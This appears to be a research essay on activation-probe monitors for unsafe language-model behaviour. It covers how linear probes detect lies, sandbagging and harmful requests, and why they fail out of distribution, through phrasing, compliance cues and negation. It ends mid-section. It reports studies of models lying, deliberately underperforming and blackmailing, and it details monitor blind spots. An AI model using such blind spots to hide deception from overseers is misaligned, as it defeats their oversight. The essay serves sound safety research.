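# Should activation monitors for unsafe behaviour trade accuracy on familiar data for low-dimensional robustness?

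## What an activation monitor reads, and what it means to restrict it

An activation monitor is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal computations instead of its text. It turns the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation into a score for some behaviour, such as deceiving the user or helping with a cyberattack, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough.

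The main attraction of activation monitors is that they need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs such probes in its Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic in which activation probes are "Layer 0", ahead of a language-model reviewer.

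These classifiers often do almost perfectly on data like their training set but much worse on anything else. One proposed remedy is to let the classifier use less of what the model computes.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per activation, according to *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026). The larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. A single one of these numbers may not mean anything, so researchers look for directions, which are unit vectors in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which may track a property such as whether a statement is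 false.

The usual classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds everything up, adds an offset b, and squashes the result to lie between 0 and 1:

s = w · x + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

To find the weights w, developers collect examples with a label y (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and run logistic regression, which minimizes

Σ −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

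The sum is the cross-entropy, which grows large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The λ term is L2 regularization, which penalizes long weight vectors more strongly as λ increases. A raw-activation probe is one that can put weight on every dimension of the activation.

A monitor has to pool a conversation's many tokens into one score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of doing this: the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, the highest mean within a sliding window, a softmax average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and an "attention" average whose weights the probe learns. The attention, mean and softmax versions did best on their data, and the last token did consistently badly. No method is best in every case. If an attack takes up 10 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt, and those tokens score +5 while the rest score −1, the mean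 is about −0.99 and misses the attack, while the maximum is +5. But the maximum is also more likely to raise false alarms on long harmless documents, because a single token that scores high by chance is enough.

Finally, the operator turns the probe into a monitor by picking a threshold, usually by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for instance, tests a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with the threshold set so that the probe refuses 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats.

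### Two ways to grade a score

Most papers on probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability. Draw one unsafe example with score S⁺ and one safe example with score S⁻ at random; then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the monitor tends to rank safe examples above unsafe ones. This measure does not depend on a threshold. An operator cares more about recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of unsafe examples the monitor catches when its threshold flags, say, 1% of the safe ones.

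A monitor can have a high AUROC but zero recall at a low false positive rate. Suppose it scores 100 safe conversations and 10 unsafe ones. Five of the safe ones (perhaps homework on computer security) score above every unsafe one, and the other 95 score below them all. Of the 1,000 pairs of one safe and one unsafe conversation, 950 are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.95. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor can flag only one safe conversation, so the threshold has to be above all 10 unsafe scores and recall is zero. At 5%, it can flag all five high-scoring safe conversations, so the threshold can be below the unsafe scores and recall is 100%.

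Real probes show the same gap, though less starkly. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, but the best one caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. Gao tested a monitor for an AI agent that reads tool outputs containing planted instructions. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 unsafe cases. That 5% limit applies to whole tasks of ten attempts each, so it is stricter than a 5% limit on single attempts, and Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm result.

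### Familiar data, new data and the transfer matrix

Researchers test a probe in-distribution by scoring it on examples held back from its training dataset. They test it out-of-distribution on data with different topics, formats or types of lie. The training dataset is the source, the other dataset is the target, and performance on the target is called transfer.

With several datasets, one can train a probe on each and test it on all of them. The results form a grid called the transfer matrix. The small example below uses invented figures. Each cell gives the AUROC of a raw-activation probe, then that of a restricted probe, which can use only a small chosen set of directions or features.

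| Trained on | Tested on role-play lies | Tested on hidden insider trades |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.62 → 0.78 |
| Hidden insider trades | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.98 → 0.93 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows same-dataset performance, and the other entries show transfer performance. In this example, restriction lowers same-dataset performance by 0.045 on average and raises transfer performance by 0.13.

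Scores in actual matrices can be worse than the raw figures here. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish true statements from false ones in several domains, and honest answers from lies. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on. Probes trained on ordinary factual truth transferred well to each other's domains but reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to suit the user. A probe trained on a dataset in which the user *expects* falsehoods, so that a true statement counts as the lie, scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Flipping its sign would give 0.72, but one would have to know beforehand to flip it.

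Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A single generic probe, trained on about 200 simple facts and tested on the same ten datasets, averaged 0.689.

### Why the training data cannot settle the weights

A probe that is nearly perfect on familiar data can do very badly on other data, partly because many different choices of weights fit the training data.

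*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) uses ten datasets of deception and sycophancy, each with between 84 and 599 training examples. Its main model is Llama 3.2-3B, so each example is represented by 3,072 numbers. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the examples. If the rows are linearly independent, then for any list of scores there is a weight vector w such that Xw equals that list, whether the scores are the correct labels, the reversed labels or random labels. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states more generally that a separating direction exists with high probability when there are far more dimensions than examples.

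w is also not unique. With 599 examples, there are at least 3,072 − 599 = 2,473 independent directions v for which Xv = 0. Adding any of them to w leaves every training score unchanged but shifts the score of a new activation x by v · x.

Training still returns one answer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression without regularization, on data that a linear classifier can separate, converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. L2 regularization has a similar effect, because a short weight vector can give confident scores only where the classes lie far apart. It also puts no weight on the 2,473 directions that the training examples never use. Training therefore favours a wide gap, regardless of what produces it.

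Suppose the deceptive training examples are all about finance and the honest ones are all about cooking. The two classes are 10 units apart along a topic direction and 2 units apart along a deception direction, with little scatter. The maximum-margin probe weights the two directions 5 to 1, so a change of topic moves the score by 50 and a lie moves it by 2. On new data where people lie about recipes and tell the truth about money, the probe still scores examples mainly by topic. Topic is an incidental feature here, meaning that it correlates with the label in training but may not afterwards.

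Held-back data from the same source will not expose this, since finance and cooking divide it the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-back data from the training domain. Those predictors can behave very differently in deployment. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses theorems that favour wide margins to explain why some separating directions generalize and others do not, but the standard bounds cover fresh draws from the same distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that ordinary training measures error on in-domain data, which by definition leaves out-of-distribution performance unspecified.

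Competing directions also exist in practice. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains at once, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another, and repeated. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were each accurate across the domains. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they could still find others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest. A probe trained on that one domain could use either kind, because nothing in its training data favours the kind that works across domains.

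However, the same paper estimates that the effective dimensionality of its activations is below 100, out of 8,192. Activations barely vary along most directions, so the probe has much less usable freedom than 8,192 dimensions would allow. Most of the truth datasets had about 1,200 examples, more than ten times the effective dimension, yet the domain-specific directions still appeared. This is some reason to doubt that using fewer dimensions is enough by itself.

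### Ways to restrict a probe

The simplest restriction fixes k directions in advance as the columns of a matrix U and requires w = Ua. The probe then learns k numbers (three, for example) instead of 3,072. Other methods restrict w less strictly.

- Stronger regularization raises λ. Every direction stays available, at a higher price.
- The difference of means skips the fitting: subtract the average safe activation from the average unsafe one and use the result as w. Heavily regularized logistic regression ends up pointing the same way when the classes are of equal size.
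- Principal components (PCs) are orthogonal directions ordered by how much a set of activations varies along them. The probe may use the top few, or a few that someone has picked by another criterion.
- Contrasting prompts supply directions from outside the labelled dataset. Mahadik and Skapars had the model answer as honest and as deceptive personas and let their probes use only the main axes of difference. Natarajan and colleagues paired identical statements with honest and deceptive instructions, which controls what the training data contain but leaves the probe free to weight every dimension.
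- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a handful of active features from a large learned dictionary, and the probe works on some of those features.
- Removal of nuisance directions goes the other way and keeps everything except what predicts an unwanted property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this by training a probe for the property, projecting its direction out and repeating; LEACE, a later method, computes the erasure by formula.
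- Invariance objectives change the goal of training. They need data from several environments, meaning settings between which the incidental features vary. Invariant risk minimization, as Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, summarize it, pushes a representation to be equally predictive in all of them, and a variant called V-REx penalizes differences in error between them. Domain-adversarial training, which *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) builds on, instead trains features to be uninformative about a named nuisance.

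### What the trade is, exactly

When does a loss on the diagonal buy a larger gain off it, and is the loss necessary?

Restricting a probe to fixed directions cannot improve its best possible fit to the training examples, because the raw probe could already use every weight vector the restricted probe can. It can still improve the score on held-out data from the same source if the raw probe was fitting noise. Dropping an incidental feature such as topic loses no accuracy if the deception direction cleanly separates the finance examples from the cooking examples by itself. If the deception signal is noisy, the raw probe was relying on topic to get borderline cases right, and the restricted probe will get those wrong.

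How much a given loss of accuracy matters depends on the mix of data the monitor receives. With the table's invented figures, restricting the monitor raises its weighted average AUROC once more than about a quarter of its input is unfamiliar. I would not rely on that average for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms, though.

 

In the example of 110 conversations above, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 but caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

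The case for restriction can rest on any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The simplest explanation is that fewer dimensions help because a probe with fewer weights is less able to fit noise. Mahadik and Skapars include a control that tests this, a random subspace of the same size. In the finance-and-cooking example, a random subspace should help little, because projecting onto it shrinks the topic gap and the deception gap by roughly the same factor, so the topic gap stays about five times as large.

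A stronger claim is that the right dimensions help. This can be tested by holding the number of directions fixed and changing how they are chosen. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. On one insider-trading dataset, the raw probe scored 0.706, a small set of components chosen with the help of labelled target data scored 0.929, and the same number chosen by variance scored far lower. Developers lack labelled target data before deployment, so the 0.929 result shows that good directions exist but not how to find them without those labels.

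The invariance claim is that a probe should favour features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, regardless of how many dimensions the probe uses or which ones. Testing this requires at least two environments in which the incidental features differ, and a comparison with empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. Without that comparison, a gain might come from the extra variety in the data rather than the objective. ERM can be hard to beat. When Ying and colleagues pooled all their domains and trained a plain logistic regression on raw activations, it did about as well in each domain, including sycophantic lying, as the best probe trained on any single domain.

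## Diagnostic tests: do monitors on raw activations rely on incidental features?

When a probe does well on its own dataset and badly on another, it is tempting to conclude that it learned an incidental feature. That is only one of three possible causes:

- **Missing signal.** The activations the probe reads do not contain the information needed to label the target.
- **Wrong direction.** The information is there, but the probe put its weight on something else, such as topic or phrasing.
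- **Different labels.** The word "lie" may mark a false statement in the source and something else in the target, such as a statement that breaks an instruction.

Restricting a probe can help only when the probe has learned the wrong direction. It cannot recover missing information or make the probe's outputs match labels that mark something else.

One way to tell these apart is to train a fresh probe on the target dataset. If that probe scores near chance on held-out target examples, the signal is missing or a linear probe can't detect it. If it does well, something in the activations separates the two classes, though this could be an incidental feature of the target. Training one probe on both datasets is a harder test, because a single direction has to work for both. Neither test shows what the labels mean, so someone still has to check the examples.

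Researchers can also build test data in which a suspected incidental feature predicts the wrong label. A probe that relies on the feature will then score below 0.5.

### Phrasing and vocabulary in harmful requests

The most direct evidence that probes rely on wording comes from monitors for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last token's activation in seven open models, each to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same two collections.

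Detection of harmful requests collapsed on new collections. With Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) caught 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. A threshold set too high cannot fully explain this, because at the same threshold the classifier flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, another collection, which is about ten times the rate for harmful requests.

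To test how much of the probes' accuracy surface wording could explain, the researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on these datasets without understanding harm, so the probes' scores are not evidence that they understand it. This result does not show that the probes also rely on word counts.

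In a more telling experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with harmless words but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests to remove the original phrasing, the classifiers flagged at most about 17%. The rewriting sometimes produced odd sentences, and the paraphrases may simply look more like Alpaca, but in that case too the classifiers would be responding to style.

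Individual words also matter. On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the false positive rate was 40–80%.

The probes may have failed because the signal is missing or because they learned the wrong direction. Three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether a request was harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This is probably right, but the evidence is indirect, because a model given the question can work out the answer at later tokens, while the probes read the request without the question. Training a probe on the original and sanitized requests together would test the conclusion more directly.

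### Lie detectors that track obedience

For lie detectors, the incidental feature can be harder to spot than an alarming word. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models to factual questions. Half are true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants, and half are false answers they gave while playing one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count the false answers as lies because the same model gives the true answer in its default role.

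The eight probes tested came from earlier work (one in two versions). All were linear and differed mainly in their training data. On Llama-3.3-70B, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly without using the answer.

Placing both answers after the persona prompt removed this shortcut. A probe trained on statements paired with honest or dishonest instructions then fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset whose honest and dishonest responses share the same prompt, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

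One possibility is that the failing probes were tracking compliance with instructions. In the test for this, the user asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The two replies are "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rank the false reply as more honest than the true one. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked the original persona answers backwards (0.196). The DolusChat probe, which had looked robust in earlier tests, scored 0.032.

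Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. This probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test, while the closest earlier probe, trained on similar facts without the forced wrong answers, had scored 0.105. The new training data separate truth from compliance by design, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The new probe's score of 0.976 on the personas with the shared prompt is more informative.

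The new probe is still a plain logistic regression that can weight every dimension. Llama's activations therefore contained a usable truth signal, and the earlier probes had learned other directions. The list of incidental features is incomplete, though. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 on the personas with the shared prompt.

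### Who wrote the lies

Models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers often train probes on the monitored model's activations as it reads lies written by people or other models. The probes may then learn features of that text that are absent when the model writes its own lies.

Kirch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, tested how well probes generalise for eight behaviours. The effect of the text's origin varied by behaviour. Changing the domain of the data reduced probe performance more, with the largest drop for deception.

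Authorship can mislead a detector if it correlates with the label. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, using probes on embeddings of the text instead of activations. The probes had learned which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models but only 2% when the comparison stayed within one model.

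Training on a model's own lies avoids this problem but is not enough to produce a general detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to recognize their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on the others. These detectors are whole fine-tuned models, not probes, so the limitations of a small classifier cannot explain the gap. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did. For example, detectors trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters transferred well to models underperforming at chess.

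### Negation and the choice of layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", are true. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-back statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

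This pattern could arise if early layers represent only whether the city and the country belong together. They do in a true affirmative statement but not in a true negated one, so a probe that learned this feature would reverse its ranking on negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues measured two directions that separate true statements from false ones. The polarity-dependent direction reverses between affirmative and negated statements, while the general direction stays the same for both. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

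Negated statements are also easy to separate on their own fairly early in the model, so a probe trained only on them would not have revealed the problem, which is that the two kinds of statement need opposite weights. In the early layers, the general direction is weak, so restricting the probe to it would leave little signal. Reading a later layer fixes the problem without any restriction.

### One direction or many

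Ying and colleagues found low transfer scores, about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and about 0.28 with the inverted dataset, where the user expects falsehoods. The details of the two datasets suggest different causes for the two failures, although the scores alone look like evidence that models have several unrelated notions of truth.

Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies in the inverted dataset because its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on these labels learns to score true statements as lies, so a result below 0.5 on ordinary truth is expected. That result reflects the different labels and is little evidence of whether the probe is robust.

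The sycophancy dataset is more puzzling. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions neutrally, then asked again with a user who claimed relevant expertise and gave an answer. If the model first said A but switched to D when the user preferred D, they counted the second answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user preferred A and the model said A. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

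A probe trained on these examples scored above 0.95, so the activations do contain the signal. The probe trained on all domains together also succeeded, so one direction can work for both ordinary truth and sycophancy, even though probes trained on ordinary truth alone don't learn it.

To explain the transfer scores, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98%. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

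cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations, which contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair of dimensions. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. The expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

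A two-dimensional example shows why the weighting matters. Let two probes have weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the target's activations have variance 1 along the first dimension and 0.0001 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.0009)/(1 + 0.0009), or about 0.998. The weights differ only on the second dimension, which hardly varies, so the probes rank the examples almost identically.

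The real activations also barely vary along most dimensions. Plain cosines between the probes were near zero for most pairs of domains, including one pair with an AUROC of 0.99 (definitional to empirical truth) and one with an AUROC of 0.60 (sycophancy to definitional truth). Near-zero cosines between probes are therefore poor evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

The R² of 0.98 is partly expected, because the probe trained on the target ranks the target's examples almost perfectly, and another probe whose scores correlate with it will usually rank them well too. Calculating the correlation also requires a probe trained on the target's labels. Developers do not have those labels for an unfamiliar kind of lie, so the formula can explain transfer after the fact but cannot predict it for a new deployment.

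Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples from domains it had trained on, which doesn't show whether the direction that joint training finds generalises to new domains. The probe could be adding up several narrow cues, each useful in a few domains and uninformative elsewhere. It would then do well on every training domain but could still fail on a new one. A stricter test would leave one domain out of training and score the probe on that domain.

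Steering experiments give some support to the idea that the general truth direction is a sum of domain-specific ones. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along various truth directions and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers. Shifts along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the test questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from factual data. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones that is useful for monitoring but that the model itself does not use.

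Training a model to be a chat assistant also seems to change how well probes transfer. In the Llama-3.3-70B family, probes trained on four kinds of ordinary truth averaged 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model, before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat model. Weak transfer may therefore partly reflect how developers trained the model, and a probe checked on one version may need checking again on the next.

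### When the information is not there yet

A monitor that raises an alarm before the model acts could stop the action, but the activations at that point may not determine what the model will do. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, presented at ICML 2026) tested three ways of predicting misbehaviour in advance, each on a different model.

The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the opening of an unsafe response, to predict whether the model would continue it. Probes could identify the prompt's domain from these activations with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting whether the model would continue reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained probes on one domain and tested them on another,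 five of the six train-test pairs showed no positive transfer.

Such a probe could easily pick up the domain instead of the behaviour. But the gap between 0.999 and 0.801 also suggests that the signal for future behaviour is weak at that token. If so, removing the domain information would stop the probe from relying on it but wouldn't strengthen the signal.

A test by Fomin and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B, using directions for emotion concepts in a blackmail scenario, shows the limit more clearly. They compared two prompts that begin identically and found that the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the prompts diverged. This must be the case, because the model computes each token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. If the later difference decides whether the model resorts to blackmail, no probe on the earlier tokens can tell the two cases apart.

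In their third test, a direction more clearly tracked the wrong thing, identifying a fine-tuned model rather than its unsafe actions. The direction separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from its base with an AUC of 1.000, but its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken before the assistant's turn or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response.

### Labels that may not mark lies

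*Liars' Bench*, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), tests lie detectors on more than simple false facts. Open models generated the lies, and the datasets vary why the model lies and what the lie is about (the world, the model itself or something in its context). In one dataset, the user asks whether the model knows how to do something hazardous. A denial counts as a lie if the model's other answers show that it does know.

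*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that a standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12 on this dataset. The paper's own probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, trained with 1,000 examples from DolusChat, did about as badly, with five types that read the response, including one limited to two dimensions, scoring between 0.12 and 0.19. On Gemma-2-27B the same types scored between 0.35 and 0.54, so the strong inversion does not hold for every model.

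An AUROC of 0.12 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe must be picking up a consistent signal that points the wrong way. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent denials under safety pressure in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the probe tracks compliance. The honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie resembles an ordinary refusal. A probe that tracks compliance would therefore rank the two backwards, as the DolusChat probe did in the test with square brackets. That test used a different model, so the connection between the two results is a conjecture.

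Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on the target itself, using the model's activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?". It scored 0.94 or 0.95, depending on the layer. A probe that read the same follow-up tokens but was trained on the source is the fair comparison, and it scored 0.42 and 0.12. The activations therefore contain a difference between the two classes that the source-trained probe missed.

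It is less clear whether that something is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report label noise in the benchmark's harm-pressure data, which include the hazardous-knowledge questions. They also doubt that many models fine-tuned to lie are actually lying. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. A model trained to call the sky green, for example, might come to believe it, or might repeat the words by reflex without believing otherwise.

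One of the benchmark's datasets uses a model fine-tuned to know the user's gender and keep it secret. Cooney and colleagues used unrelated tasks to check whether the model believed the user had that gender. A model that believes the user is female should choose feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French. The benchmark's model did this much less reliably than models they trained themselves. The target-trained probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* still scored 1.00 on this dataset, so a perfect score on the target's labels evidently does not establish that the labels mark lies.

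However, the probes still performed poorly when the labels were cleaner. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. They tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses output probabilities, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers. The detectors' median scores were 0.81–0.85 on lies elicited by a prompt, but only 0.50–0.65 on the 13 models. Doubtful labels may explain some failures on earlier benchmarks, but they don't explain this one well.

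The same doubt applies to sycophancy. A user who claims a doctorate may persuade the model, in which case its new answer is not a lie. Ying and colleagues found that the model gave in more often when it was less confident in its original answer. They got similar results whether they kept only examples with a confident original answer or only those with a correct one, but neither filter rules out that the user persuaded the model. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, which changed about a quarter of them. In a setting where the model judged views presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

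### Probes that do transfer

Some raw-activation probes do well outside their training data. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among five kinds of ordinary truth. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for high-stakes conversations on synthetic data, and these also did well on other data.

Probes can also transfer well because of incidental features. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on the other two. All six transfer scores were 1.0. But every lie came from the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

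Poor transfer between two datasets, however, shows only that training on the source did not find a general direction; one may still exist. For example, Cooney and colleagues' probes did badly on one kind of hidden-goal model, but later probes found the signal they had missed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on a much more varied collection of falsehoods and tested them in the same setting. These probes separated transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

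Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned models that deny having a particular goal, one of which is lying and the other honest. They removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

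Phrasing cannot explain this result, because the text contains nothing a monitor could use. Some other difference between the two fine-tuned models might explain it. Comparing a single model's true goal with other goals is less open to that objection, because the model stays the same.

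## Theory: when discarding directions helps a linear classifier and when it hurts

A classifier with two features shows how restriction can help or hurt. Let the label y be +1 for a deceptive conversation and −1 for an honest one, with both equally common. A stable feature has mean y and variance 1 in all data. An incidental feature, such as resemblance to a role-play template, has mean 1.5y and variance 1 in the training data. Given the label, the two features are independent and normally distributed.

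The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score stable + 1.5 × incidental. On deceptive training examples, this score has mean 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 and standard deviation √3.25, or about 1.80. The classifier is right when the score has the same sign as the label, which happens with probability Φ(3.25/1.80), or about 96%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A classifier restricted to the stable feature is right with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

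In deployment, the incidental feature may lose its link to the label and have a mean of 0 for both classes. The mean score on deceptive conversations then drops to 1 while the scatter stays the same, and accuracy falls to Φ(1/1.80), or about 71%. If the link reverses and the feature's mean becomes −1.5y, the mean score is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 and accuracy is 24%.

| Features used | Training data | Link lost | Link reversed |
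|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 96% | 71% | 24% |
| Stable only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Incidental only | 93% | 50% | 7% |

Which classifier is better overall depends on the share q of inputs that have shifted. If restriction loses L points of accuracy on familiar inputs and gains G points on shifted ones, the two classifiers tie when

q = L / (L + G)

A classifier that reads only the stable feature is 12.3 points less accurate than the full classifier on familiar inputs. It is 13.1 points more accurate when the link is lost, so the two break even when about 48% of inputs have shifted. When the link reverses, it is 59.7 points more accurate, and the break-even share is about 17%. In an intermediate case, the template stays common but honest and deceptive conversations use it equally often. The template feature's mean is then +1.5 or −1.5 at random, the full classifier is right 60% of the time, and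 the break-even share is 34%.

The two restricted classifiers in the table each use one feature, but one keeps its accuracy under the shift and the other falls to chance. The number of features therefore matters less than which ones the developer keeps. A developer who chose by accuracy on familiar data would pick the wrong feature, since the incidental one scores 93% there and the stable one 84%.

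When a monitor may flag only 1% of honest conversations, restricting the classifier hurts performance on familiar data more than the accuracies indicate. The full classifier catches 90% of deceptive conversations in training, while the restricted one catches 37%. But once the link is lost, the full classifier at the same threshold flags 14% of honest conversations and catches 51% of deceptive ones, while the restricted classifier still flags 1% and catches 37%. If the operator resets the full classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the new honest conversations, it catches only 11% of the deceptive ones.

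The same arithmetic gives AUROC, which for two normal distributions is Φ of the difference in mean scores divided by the square root of the summed variances. The full classifier's AUROC is 0.99 in training and falls to 0.78 when the link is lost, while the stable feature's is 0.92 in both cases. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) builds on this formula to predict any probe direction's AUROC on a new task from two statistics of that task's data.

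### The best theoretical case for dropping directions

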